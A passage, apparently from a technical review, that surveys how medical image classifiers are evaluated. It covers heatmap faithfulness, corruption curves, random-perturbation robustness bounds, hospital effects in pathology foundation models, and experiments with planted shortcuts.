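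Deletion and insertion curves can also contradict each other, as Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) found in *EvalAttAI* when they tested six heatmap methods on everyday and medical images. They proposed adding a faint copy of the heatmap to the image and measuring how much accuracy drops. This avoids fillers, but it favours plain gradients, which came out best, because a small step along the gradient changes the score more than any other step of the same size. The study also found that heatmaps from networks built or trained to tolerate noise, which tend to look more plausible, were not generally more faithful.

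### From convolutional networks to transformers

Methods designed for convolutional networks need some adaptation to work on transformers. Grad-CAM requires a grid of feature maps, so researchers treat the list of numbers for each image patch as one cell of a grid. Transformers also have attention weights, which are easy to display as a heatmap but are not specific to any diagnosis.

To compare the two kinds of heatmap fairly, Poolpol and colleagues made the gradient-based methods ignore the diagnosis too, by averaging their heatmaps over the three classes and using absolute gradients. This raised Grad-CAM's deletion area from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the 0.512 for random removal. A heatmap of the last layer's attention weights scored 0.407, so much of Grad-CAM's advantage on this transformer came from being specific to a diagnosis.

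Repetto and colleagues tested how stable heatmaps remain when images are altered, using two methods made for transformers. AttnLRP extends layer-wise relevance propagation to attention layers, and LibraGrad is based on gradients. On skin images and a standard vision transformer, AttnLRP's heatmaps changed much less under deliberate attacks, with a structural similarity of 0.95 against 0.59 for LibraGrad. Under JPEG compression, AttnLRP still scored higher on structural similarity (0.76 against 0.42), but LibraGrad scored higher on the less strict measure (0.79 against 0.59).

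Repetto and colleagues' figures show that results for one transformer may not hold for another. Under the same attack on skin images, AttnLRP's structural similarity was 0.95 on the standard vision transformer and 0.71 on MedViT, a transformer designed for medical images, although both networks classified the original images with an accuracy of 0.93. The figures cannot show whether transformers have steadier heatmaps than convolutional networks, because the study used different methods for each.

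## Corruption curves and feature plots, 2018–2026

A heatmap describes a single prediction. Corruption curves and feature plots show how a network behaves across hundreds or thousands of images.

### Building a corruption curve

To build a corruption curve, a tester applies one type of corruption to every test image at several graded strengths and runs the network at each strength. The curve plots accuracy against severity. A second line can show the network's average confidence, the probability assigned to its predicted class. If accuracy falls but confidence does not, users cannot tell from the confidence scores that the network is making more errors.

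Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks to Common Corruptions*, followed this procedure for microscope images of tissue and cells. They imitated nine problems: JPEG compression, pixelation, poor focus, movement, changes in brightness, saturation and hue, pen marks on the slide, and air bubbles under the glass. With five levels of severity for each, every image had 45 altered copies. If $E_{c,s}$ is the error rate under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, and $E_0$ is the error rate on clean images, two numbers summarise all the curves:

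$$CE = \frac{1}{45}\sum_{c=1}^{9}\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{c,s}, \qquad rCE = \frac{CE}{E_0}$$

The corruption error, $CE$, is the average error on altered images. The relative corruption error, $rCE$, compares it with the error on clean ones.

Suppose two networks are both right on 90% of clean images, and a tester blurs the images at five levels.

| Severity of blur | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
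| Network A, accuracy | 90% | 86% | 82% | 78% | 74% | 70% |
| Network A, confidence | 91% | 87% | 83% | 79% | 75% | 71% |
| Network B, accuracy | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 65% | 55% |
| Network B, confidence | 91% | 91% | 91% | 91% | 90% | 90% |

For this one corruption, both networks have an average error of 22% and a relative error of 2.2, but their curves differ greatly. A gets steadily worse and less confident as blur increases. B tolerates moderate blur, then fails suddenly while remaining 90% confident. In a clinic where 90% of images have level 1 blur and 10% have level 5, B would be right more often (86.5% against 84.4%), but its errors on the worst images would be harder to catch. The average and relative errors weight every blur level equally, although the levels are not equally common in any real clinic.

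### Equal accuracy, unequal robustness

*Generalizability vs. Robustness* (2018), an early medical study, tested networks with adversarial images instead of graded corruptions. The researchers fine-tuned three networks to sort skin lesions into ten classes, using a library of 1,300 photographs. InceptionV4 and the much smaller MobileNet had nearly the same accuracy on clean images, at 80–81%, but on the adversarial images InceptionV4 lost 17 percentage points and MobileNet lost 25.

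The third network, InceptionV3, lost only 7 percentage points of accuracy, but it had started at 71%. Its accuracy averaged about 64% across the attacks, compared with about 63% for InceptionV4. Whether it counts as more robust depends on whether one measures the drop in accuracy or the accuracy that remains.

The relative corruption error can also favor networks that perform poorly on clean images. Zhang, Sun and colleagues compared ten convolutional networks on PatchCamelyon, a collection of lymph node images with and without cancer. AlexNet, the oldest design, had the best ratio (1.80), but only because it had the highest error on clean images (14.94%). Its error on corrupted images was the second highest. MobileNetV2 had the lowest clean error (9.68%) and the worst ratio (2.75).

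A fairer comparison uses two networks with nearly the same clean error. On a collection of cervical cell images, ResNet34 and ResNet50 had clean errors of 12.92% and 12.96%, averaged over three training runs, but their average errors on corrupted images were 28.38% and 31.61%.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues also checked whether confidence fell as severity rose. For each image and corruption, they listed the confidence values in order from the clean image to the most damaged copy and calculated the percentage of pairs in the wrong order. The networks scored between 36% and 54%, and random confidence would score 50%. The exact percentages are doubtful because the printed formula divides by the number of pairs among five values, but there are six. A network could also reasonably stay confident about many of the corrupted images, since experts could still recognise 118 of 135 lymph node images and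 127 of 135 cervical ones.

Such a benchmark is most useful if it predicts performance on new data. The test set of cervical images came from more than six hospitals that had supplied no training images. Error on this test set had almost no correlation with error on the clean validation images (−0.02), but a correlation of 0.45 with error on the corrupted images. For PatchCamelyon, the correlations were 0.37 for clean images and 0.51 for corrupted ones. (The paper's introduction assigns the first pair of figures to PatchCamelyon, but its results section assigns them to the cervical images.) Each correlation is based on 30 trained networks, many of which share a design, so the improvement could be much smaller than it looks. Even a correlation of 0.45 accounts for only a fifth of the variation between networks, and simple corruptions can underestimate the effect of moving to a new hospital.

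### What a fall in accuracy hides

The scaphoid is a small bone in the wrist, and its fractures can be too faint for a person to see on an X-ray. In *Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification*, Lin, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested a fracture classifier on 640 X-rays from a hospital in Taiwan and on 43 altered versions of that test set. Accuracy was 92.0% on the clean images and fell with increasing blur to 90.3%, 84.2%, 80.8%, 76.3%, 72.5% and 72.0%.

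The researchers also increased local contrast with a technique commonly used to make X-rays easier to read. At the strongest setting, accuracy was 77.0%, about the same as with the fourth level of blur. The counts below, calculated from the published percentages, show that the errors were of opposite kinds.

| Test images | Accuracy | Fractures missed (of 295) | False alarms (of 345) |
|---|---|---|---|
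| Clean | 92.0% | 26 | 25 |
| Blurred, fourth level | 76.3% | 27 | 125 |
| Contrast enhanced, strongest level | 77.0% | 136 | 11 |

Blur made the network classify healthy bones as fractured, and enhancement made it miss nearly half the fractures. A curve of accuracy alone would show the two as equally harmful, so a medical corruption curve should plot sensitivity and specificity separately. The network used a fixed threshold of 0.5. Part of the loss in performance may therefore come from a shift in all the scores, which a new threshold could correct, and a curve of AUROC would help show how much of the loss this explains.

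Lin and colleagues also tested whether a measure of image quality could predict accuracy. They pooled the altered images, except the contrast-enhanced ones, and sorted them into 25 groups by structural similarity to the originals. Accuracy rose almost linearly with similarity, but pooling hides large differences between types of damage. An image can look nearly unchanged and still have lost the fine line that marks a fracture. Accuracy was 76.3% for images blurred at the fourth level, which had a similarity of 0.92, but 86.1% for JPEG-compressed images with a similarity of 0.91.

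The paper's discussion gives accuracies of about 90% and above 81% for the two strongest JPEG compression settings, but its table gives 86.1% and 76.6%. The discussion's suggestion that hospitals could compress their files heavily is based on the higher figures, and the table does not support it.

Some tests reproduced a common practice instead of a single corruption. Doctors sometimes share X-rays as screenshots, so the researchers opened the original files in two viewing programs and captured the screen. Accuracy was 86.3%, 82.8% or 78.1%, depending on the program and the resolution. A screenshot combines resizing, changed contrast and other effects, and separate curves for each would not show their combined effect on accuracy.

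### Random perturbations and the meaning of no failures

A corruption curve usually applies one fixed version of each corruption at each level. Probabilistic robustness treats the perturbation as random. For an image $x$ with true label $y$, a network $f$ and a random perturbation $\delta$ drawn from a stated distribution $D$, it is the probability of a correct prediction:

$$R(x) = \Pr_{\delta \sim D}\big[f(x+\delta) = y\big]$$

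The robustness value is defined for a particular distribution of image corruptions, so a network has one value for random brightness changes and another for random motion blur. Changing the range of the blur also changes the value.

Testers sample random perturbations to estimate how often a network misclassifies an image. Suppose a network classifies an X-ray correctly under all of 300 independent random perturbations. If the true failure rate were $p$, the chance of seeing no failures would be $(1-p)^{300}$. At $p = 1\%$, this chance is $0.99^{300} = 0.049$, and it is smaller at higher failure rates, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. With no failures in $n$ trials, the 95% upper limit is about $3/n$, so a limit of 0.1% needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. One failure in 300 trials raises the limit from about 1% to about 1.6%.

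This bound applies only to this X-ray and to the type of perturbation that the tester sampled. A network that passed 300 random brightness changes could still misclassify a blurred image. To make a claim about patients in general, the tester has to sample a new patient for each trial, because 30 perturbations of each of ten patients are not 300 independent tests. A random search can also miss rare failures that an adversarial search would find. If 0.5% of perturbations cause an error, 300 random trials have a 22% chance of finding none.

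Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao averaged such probabilities over 7,180 test images of bowel tissue. The larger network, ResNet-50, did better than ResNet-18 when images were out of focus (72.32% against 66.03%) but no better when their colour saturation changed (76.89% against 77.03%). They do not report how many random versions of each image they drew, so readers cannot calculate a bound for any single image.

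Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Medical image pretraining-based transfer learning for generalizable and robust diagnosis*, tested networks that classify bone tumours from a crop of the X-ray. In practice the box around the tumour will vary with whoever draws it, so they moved each box at random by up to 30% in each direction, 50 times, and compared the resulting AUROCs. Networks pretrained on medical images were more stable than those pretrained on everyday photographs. Fifty trials are enough for that comparison but give only a weak guarantee about one patient. Even if a network classified that patient's X-ray correctly in all 50, its failure rate could still be 5.8%.

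A test set can also mix clean and perturbed images. In *Towards the Generation of Medical Imaging Classifiers Robust to Common Perturbations*, Chuah, Yan and colleagues (2024) kept the strength of each perturbation the same and varied the share of test images that received it, with 200 random selections for each share. Average error plotted against this share must form a straight line. If the error is 10% on clean images and 40% on noisy ones, a test set with 20% noisy images has an expected error of 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%. The two end points therefore determine the line, and the repeated selections add only the spread around it. The more informative result is that networks trained on some perturbed images did significantly better on perturbed test images and about as well on clean ones.

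### From a curve to single images

A point on a corruption curve may represent hundreds of errors. To fix them, a developer needs to see which images the network misclassified and why. Visualisation researchers have built interactive tools for this, but for general images rather than medical ones.

*VisMoDAI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) links corruption curves to individual images. The tool tests an image-captioning model with 16 corruptions at five severities, and line charts show the model's performance at each level. Users can see which abilities suffered, such as recognising objects, naming colours or counting, then open a scatterplot and inspect individual images. The tool is meant to help them find groups of images that the model handles badly and choose extra training data for those groups. Wang and colleagues mention medical diagnosis as a field where such models might be used,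 but they demonstrated the tool on captioning. In the scaphoid study, a similar tool could let a radiologist select the fourth level of blur and look through the 125 false alarms.

*Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) presents AEVis, a tool for examining how a network processes adversarial images, not random noise as the title suggests. AEVis finds the internal units most responsible for a prediction and the connections between them, then compares these paths for a normal image and an altered one. The user starts with an overview of the layers, looks for the layer where the two paths separate, and then examines its feature maps and individual units. In one example, a network classified an altered photograph of a panda as a monkey. The comparison showed that units that normally respond to a panda's ears did not respond, so later units did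 not detect its face.

When selecting units, AEVis also uses gradients to estimate how much each one affects the prediction, because response strength alone can mislead. In a photograph of a sheepdog with a ball, for example, the most active unit detected the ball. Liu and colleagues developed the method for everyday images, where users can easily recognise an ear or a ball. Users might find it harder to name what a unit responds to in a tissue sample.

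### How feature plots work

A feature plot takes the numbers that a network computes for each image, often a thousand or more, and reduces them to a single dot on a flat page. The two usual methods are t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) and UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection), neither of which needs labels. The researcher colours the dots afterwards, for instance by disease in one plot and then by hospital in a second plot of the same dots.

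For every pair of images, t-SNE calculates a similarity $p_{ij}$ from their features and a similarity $q_{ij}$ from the positions of their dots. It begins with an arbitrary arrangement and moves the dots to reduce the mismatch

$$\sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

UMAP links each image to its nearest neighbours, then arranges the dots by pulling linked images together and pushing others apart. Both methods are designed mainly to keep close neighbours together, and they distort most other distances.

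Any flat plot of these images can distort distances. If images from four hospitals form four equally distant groups, no flat drawing can show this, because at most three points on a page can all be the same distance from one another. If the groups are drawn at the corners of a square, those on opposite corners look 41% farther apart than those on adjacent corners. The methods also add their own distortions. The t-SNE formula heavily penalizes separating two similar images but only lightly penalizes drawing two dissimilar ones together, so the gaps between clusters carry little information. Both methods also adjust their distance scale to how crowded each neighbourhood is, so a tight cluster and a loose one can look equally large. Changing the random start or the number of neighbours can rearrange the plot.

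A cluster in the plot is therefore a reason to measure the original features. The absence of a cluster is even weaker evidence, because the network may encode the hospital in a direction that the plot doesn't show.

### Hospital effects in pathology models

Feature plots have been most clearly useful in pathology, where laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue in slightly different ways. Many pathology classifiers now start from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on huge numbers of mostly unlabelled tissue images. Hospitals and companies then train small classifiers on its features. If those features depend heavily on which hospital an image came from, every classifier trained on them may have the same problem.

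de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten such models on 2,000 small images of five cancer types from five centres. In the t-SNE plot for the model Phikon-v2, the dots formed confused groups when coloured by cancer type and almost perfect groups when coloured by centre. The numbers agreed with the picture. A simple classifier trained on Phikon-v2's features identified the centre with an accuracy of 99.3% and the cancer type with 83.0%.

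To compare models, the researchers introduced a robustness index. They took each image's 50 nearest neighbours in the original features, counted how many shared its cancer type and how many shared its centre, and divided the first total by the second. Virchow2 scored 1.2 and was the only model above 1. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74.

They also looked at the errors of a classifier that gives each image the most common label among its neighbours. If centres had no influence, about 20% of the neighbours responsible for a wrong answer would come from the same centre as the image. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest such neighbours did. This is better evidence of a shortcut than the plot, because it connects the clustering to wrong diagnoses. It applies most directly to classifiers that use neighbours, but logistic regression was also more likely to misclassify the images that these classifiers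 got wrong because of the centre.

The original index is flawed because neighbours that share both the cancer type and the centre count in both the numerator and the denominator, which pulls the result towards 1. PathoROB, a public benchmark that de Jong and others published in June 2026, uses a revised index that excludes them. The revised index is the fraction of neighbours that match on cancer type among those that match on only one of the two properties. Suppose that of 50 neighbours, 25 match on both, 5 on cancer type only, 15 on centre only and 5 on neither. The original index is 30/40 = 0.75, and the revised one is 5/20 = 0.25.

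PathoROB covers 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute that helped develop it, the researchers could identify an image's hospital from the features of 20 foundation models with 88–98% accuracy. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for prostate cancer, cites revised index scores of 0.463 to 0.877 from an earlier version of the PathoROB work, with higher scores for models trained on more data.

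Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, found that the revised index can depend on a minority of the images. On Camelyon, a collection of lymph node images, the benchmark's settings led them to compare each image with only its 11 nearest neighbours. For most images, each of the 11 matched the image on both properties or on neither. The calculation excludes such images, which left between 10% and 46% of the images, a different set for each model.

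For each image, the alternative measure finds the five nearest images with the same biology from another hospital and the five nearest with different biology from the same hospital. It compares the two average distances and gives a margin between −1 and 1, which is negative if the hospital matters more than the biology. Every image gets a score, so the results show how many patients' images are at risk as well as the typical score. The table compares the three measures for six models. The original index was calculated on a different set of images, so only its ranking of the models can be compared with the other two measures.

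| Model | Original index, de Jong and colleagues | Revised index on Camelyon, Grisi and colleagues | Median margin on Camelyon | Images with a margin of zero or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 1.2 | 0.806 | 0.20 | 12.9% |
| Virchow | 0.93 | 0.751 | 0.16 | 22.1% |
| UNI2-h | 0.93 | 0.515 | 0.04 | 37.0% |
| UNI | 0.88 | 0.108 | −0.03 | 65.1% |
| Phikon | 0.84 | 0.009 | −0.20 | 90.5% |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 | 0.019 | −0.21 | 93.2% |

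The measures mostly rank the models in the same order, which makes the large differences between models credible. They also detect hospital effects that a plot can miss. In BIFOLD's t-SNE plot of some of the Camelyon images, Virchow2's dots divide mainly into tumour and normal tissue, but Grisi and colleagues could identify the hospital from Virchow2's features with a balanced accuracy of 95.7%. About one image in eight lay closer to the other tissue type from its own hospital than to its own tissue type from another hospital.

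DINOv2-B, a network trained on everyday photographs, had a better median margin than 11 of the 20 pathology models but was the worst at telling tumour from normal tissue, so a good margin alone does not make a model useful. Among the pathology models, however, those with higher margins lost less accuracy when Grisi and colleagues trained simple classifiers on data that contained a hospital shortcut.

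Developers can reduce the effect without replacing the foundation model. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) describes thousands of classifiers trained on features from eight models, using 27,042 slides from 6,155 patients. Extra penalties during training made the classifiers less sensitive to technical differences and more accurate. In the PathoROB study, corrections to the images or features reduced errors caused by differences between hospitals but did not eliminate them.

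Corruption curves would not have revealed this weakness. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, summarised the curves of 12 pathology models by the area under AUROC plotted against severity. At each severity level, they searched for the most harmful version of a perturbation, so their curves are closer to worst-case performance than to performance under ordinary image degradation. Phikon-v2 and Virchow2 were consistently among the best models, although they are at opposite ends of the table above. In a second test, Yajnik and colleagues grouped images by their features, trained on four groups and tested on the fifth. Virchow2's performance fell little, while Phikon and other early models had some of the largest drops. These results are much closer to the ranking by hospital effects.

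## Planted shortcuts and automated heatmap audits, 2019–2026

Researchers who know which hospital supplied each tissue image can directly measure the hospital's effect on a network's features. Most shortcuts are not labeled this way, and ordinary test scores often do not reveal them because, as the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out, the test images tend to contain the same shortcuts. Developers often look for shortcuts with heatmaps instead. To test how well heatmaps reveal shortcuts, researchers have planted shortcuts in training images so that they knew in advance what a heatmap should mark.

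### Training networks to use the right region

*Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) tests the common assumption that a network that does well on new data should have heatmaps that mark the relevant part of the image. The researchers trained networks to ignore everything outside that part, then checked whether performance and heatmaps improved together.

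Their synthetic task was to tell images with one cross from images with two. In the training images, a small box appeared in the lower left corner when there was one cross and in the lower right corner when there were two. The test images had the opposite arrangement. A network that relied on the box would rank every pair of test images wrongly and have an AUROC of 0.

One of two chest X-ray tasks was to detect an enlarged heart in images from the NIH and from PadChest, a Spanish collection. PadChest supplied 90% of the diseased images in the training set but only 10% of those in the test set. Each set had equal numbers of diseased and healthy images, and equal numbers from each collection. A network that recognised only the collection would therefore give high scores to 10% of the diseased test images and 90% of the healthy ones. Its sensitivity and specificity would both be 10%, and its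 AUROC would be 0.10.

In the other task, detecting pneumonia, the planted shortcut was the direction of the X-ray beam. The researchers linked the direction to disease in the training set and reversed that link in the test set.

Ordinary training gave an average AUROC of 0.70 on the collection task and 0.20 on the beam task, compared with 0.93 and 0.76 without the planted correlations. On the beam task, the networks had evidently learned little besides the direction of the beam.

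To make networks ignore the shortcut, the researchers used masks marking the relevant region: the crosses, a circle that left out the edges of the heart images, and the boxes that come with the pneumonia images. They compared five ways of training with a mask. The simplest, masked training, shuffles all the pixels outside the mask. ActDiff, which the researchers introduced, shows the network both the complete image $x$ and the shuffled version $x_m$, and adds a penalty if its internal features $o$ differ:

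$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} + \lambda\,\lVert o(x_m) - o(x)\rVert$$

Adversarial training adds a second network that predicts from the features whether the image was complete or shuffled, and trains the classifier to make those predictions fail. GradMask and Right for the Right Reasons (RRR) act directly on the heatmap by penalising large gradients outside the mask, though the two methods use slightly different gradients.

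For each trained network, the researchers selected the brightest pixels in its heatmaps, matching the number of pixels in the mask, and measured how much they overlapped with the mask. The table shows averages over ten training runs, using heatmaps made with integrated gradients.

| Training method | Collection task, AUROC | Collection task, overlap | Beam task, AUROC | Beam task, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
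| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

On the images with crosses, better heatmaps went with better performance. Ordinary networks had heatmaps that marked the box and an AUROC of 0, while most of the other methods moved the heatmap to the crosses and raised the AUROC. Even here, masked training was an exception, as its networks did well on the test images although their heatmaps still marked the box.

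On the X-rays, the relationship between overlap and AUROC disappeared. ActDiff raised the AUROC on the beam task from 0.20 to 0.68, but the overlap fell from 0.05 to 0.02. On the collection task, it nearly doubled the overlap but raised the AUROC by only 0.03, less than the typical variation between training runs.

The most likely reason is the location of the shortcuts. The box in the synthetic images lay outside the mask, so a network that used it could not have a well-placed heatmap. The direction of the beam alters the appearance of the whole chest, including the lungs, so a network can detect that direction from pixels inside a box marking pneumonia. Viviano and colleagues also noted that a filter learned inside the mask can respond to similar patterns outside it, which moves the heatmap away from the mask even if the network has learned something useful.

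Overlap with a mask measures plausibility, so these results do not show that the heatmaps were unfaithful. Averaged over many images, the heatmaps did respond to the planted correlations. They emphasized the shoulders more in the collection task, and the shoulders and abdomen more in the beam task. But masked training increased this emphasis and also improved performance, so a developer who chose the network whose heatmaps emphasized the shoulders less would have picked the ordinary one, which performed worse.

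The masks did not help in every case either. When no correlation was planted, ActDiff lowered the AUROC from 0.93 to 0.63 on the heart task and from 0.76 to 0.60 on the pneumonia task. The researchers also tuned every method on validation images with the correlation reversed, and a developer who had such images would already know about the shortcut.

### Tags, stripes and blur

The masks in that study were based on knowledge of where the disease was. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues considered an engineer who receives a finished network and does not know whether it uses a shortcut, or which one.

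In one study, researchers used hand X-rays sorted into five stages of growth, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They planted a tag with a hospital's initials, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background in the training images of a single class. For the hand X-rays, this class was children before puberty.

The researchers then tested whether each network had learned the shortcut. They took images that the network had assigned to other classes, added the signal, and counted how many the network now assigned to the planted class. They treated the network as relying on the signal if more than 85% switched, and as clean if fewer than 10% switched for every signal and class.

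With networks of both kinds, they could compare heatmaps in three ways, each time using structural similarity.

The detection measure compares the shortcut network's heatmap of an image containing the signal with an ideal heatmap that marks only the signal, so a high value is good. The cause-for-concern measure compares the heatmaps of the shortcut network and a clean network for an image without the signal. A high value is bad because the shortcut network's heatmap would not alert the engineer. The false-alarm measure compares the two networks' heatmaps for an image that contains the signal. A high value means that the clean network looks as if it uses the shortcut. The table gives the results for hand X-rays.

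| Heatmap method | Tag: detection | Tag: cause for concern | Tag: false alarm | Blur: detection | Blur: cause for concern | Blur: false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

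All four methods marked the tag fairly well in images that contained it. Guided backpropagation did best, despite its failures in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, but also had the highest false-alarm score. A text tag has sharp edges, and guided backpropagation tends to mark sharp edges regardless of what the network has learned.

The other methods had a milder form of the same problem. Adebayo and colleagues compared networks' heatmaps with the ideal heatmap of the tag and found similarities of 0.46 to 0.61 for clean networks, not far below the 0.65 to 0.81 for networks that used the tag. A bright tag in a heatmap is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on it. For blur, no method's detection score exceeded 0.21, so even an engineer who suspected blur could not have confirmed it from these heatmaps.

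The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret because networks that differ only in their random starting weights can have dissimilar heatmaps, as Arun and colleagues found on chest X-rays. For the tag, three of the methods gave quite different heatmaps for shortcut and clean networks even when the tag was absent, but this difference may not come from the shortcut. Judging the scores requires the similarity between two clean networks, which the paper's tables do not include.

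The researchers tested two alternatives to heatmaps. One of them, concept activation, tests whether a network's score for a class depends on a concept the user has named. The user trains a linear classifier to separate the network's internal features for images that contain the concept, such as a hospital tag, from those for images that do not. The classifier's weights define a direction in feature space. The concept's score is the share of the class's images for which a small step in that direction raises the class score. When the researchers tested for the planted shortcuts, this method detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When they tested only for anatomical concepts, such as the wrist, the scores did not distinguish shortcut networks from clean ones.

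The other alternative lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. When a shortcut network classified an image with a hospital tag, the list contained many other tagged images. To discover the shortcut, the user has to start with a tagged image and then notice what the listed images have in common.

Two hundred people also rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 (would definitely not recommend) to 5 (definitely would). The researchers told only some of them that the networks might use a planted signal. Among those not told, the median rating of a network that used the signal was 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad heatmaps. Among those told, it was 3 with heatmaps and 2 with concept activation, the only combination that led people to reject the network. Both groups gave a 4 to a clean network shown with heatmaps, so the heatmaps may have raised some doubt about the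 network that used the signal. The participants rated dog-breed classifiers, and many had little experience of machine learning, so the study is weak evidence of how radiologists would do.

### Information that a person cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that heatmaps might contain evidence of an unknown shortcut even if people cannot find it. They also criticised the similarity measures. In a toy task, the detection measure was 1.000 for an ideal heatmap and 0.965 for one made of pure noise. The criticism is fair for that task, though the measure did separate tags from blur on the hand X-rays.

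Their alternative replaces the person with a classifier that predicts from a heatmap whether the network behind it was trained with a planted signal. For each signal, the researchers trained 100 networks with it and 100 without it. They trained the classifier on heatmaps from 70 networks of each kind, then tested it on heatmaps from the other 60 networks, made from images not used to train the classifier. The explainer divergence score is the classifier's accuracy, where 0.5 is chance.

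The score is based on information theory. With equal numbers of heatmaps from each kind of network, the classifier's average loss in bits is

$$L = 1 - D + E$$

where $D$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of heatmaps. It is 0 if the sets have identical distributions and 1 if they never overlap. $E$ is the extra loss caused by an imperfect classifier. A perfect classifier would therefore measure $D$ directly. In practice $E$ was too large, so the researchers reported accuracy instead.

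The researchers planted a signal (a small square, a stripe or random noise) in two collections of simple computer-drawn shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. The table gives accuracy with heatmaps from integrated gradients. The columns for unrelated images cover only images from other classes that did not contain the signal.

| Planted signal | dSprites, all images | dSprites, unrelated images | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, unrelated images |
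|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

People could see no sign of a shortcut in the heatmaps for unrelated images in 3dshapes, but the classifier was almost always right. Learning a shortcut for one class had evidently changed how the network processed the others.

The result from Cardozo and colleagues does not contradict the finding that people miss unknown shortcuts. It also does not provide a way to detect them, because the classifier learned from 140 networks that the researchers already knew did or did not use a shortcut. All the networks were trained with the same recipe, and those with a shortcut were all trained with the same signal. A hospital that buys one network has no such collection. The researchers did not test whether a classifier trained on networks that rely on stripes would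 recognise one that relies on squares, and they did not try medical images.

### Three artefacts on chest X-rays

A study of chest X-rays gave a more favourable result for heatmaps. In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) trained networks to detect an enlarged heart in CheXpert images. They planted a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, or a slanting dark area that hid part of the bottom of the image. The signal appeared in 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the diseased training images and in the same share of diseased test images. As the share rose, the AUROC increased to almost 1, even though the network became less trustworthy.

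The researchers compared six methods. To test whether a heatmap highlighted the signal, they calculated the fraction of the signal's pixels that were among the brightest 10% of the heatmap. A random heatmap would score about 0.10. They also measured the correlation between each image's heatmaps with and without the signal, where lower was better. They used only images for which the network's diagnosis changed when they added or removed the signal, so they knew the network relied on it.

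SHAP and Attri-Net did best. SHAP divides the image into patches, hides many combinations of them, and averages how much revealing each patch changes the score. This helps when evidence is repeated. In the earlier example of an X-ray with two copies of a hospital marker, covering either copy alone changed nothing, but covering both lowered the score by 3.0. SHAP reveals the markers in both orders. The first marker revealed adds 3.0 and the second adds nothing, so each gets an average of 1.5 and appears in the heatmap.

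SHAP did extremely well on the tag but struggled with the bright lines. Sun and colleagues suggested that a SHAP patch can easily cover a small tag. A thin line, however, crosses many patches without filling any. Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation did poorly, and guided backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the network had learned the shortcut.

Attri-Net is a classifier that bases its diagnoses only on its own heatmaps. For each disease, a generator maps the changes that would move the image to the opposite class, and a logistic regression makes the diagnosis from these maps. Attri-Net had the most balanced results, and in the published examples it was the only method that marked the bright lines clearly. However, the other five methods explained a ResNet-50, so the comparison is between different networks as well as different methods.

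A later paper, *Attri-Net* (2024), planted the text "CXR-ROOM1" in images of enlarged hearts. The method also produces a summary picture for each disease, and the text was readable in the one for enlarged hearts, so a user could find this shortcut without already suspecting a tag. The text was faintly visible in the picture for oedema too, although the researchers had not planted it for that condition. They suggested that the network had picked it up because the two conditions often occur together.

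### Why the results differ

The findings of these studies are more consistent than their titles suggest. Several methods mark a shortcut if it is a small, visible object and the tester has images that contain it. Adebayo et al. and Sun et al. both found this for hospital tags. Both studies also give reason to distrust guided backpropagation, because its results could be similar whether or not the network used the shortcut.

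The task is harder for a user who doesn't know about the shortcut. They may never look at an image that contains it, which is the situation the cause-for-concern measure imitates. The risk depends on how common the shortcut is. If a tag appears in 20% of a hospital's images, ten random images have an 89% chance of including at least one with the tag. If it appears in 1%, the chance is 10%. The user also has to decide whether a bright tag in a heatmap means that the model relies on it, and the false-alarm scores show that it may not.

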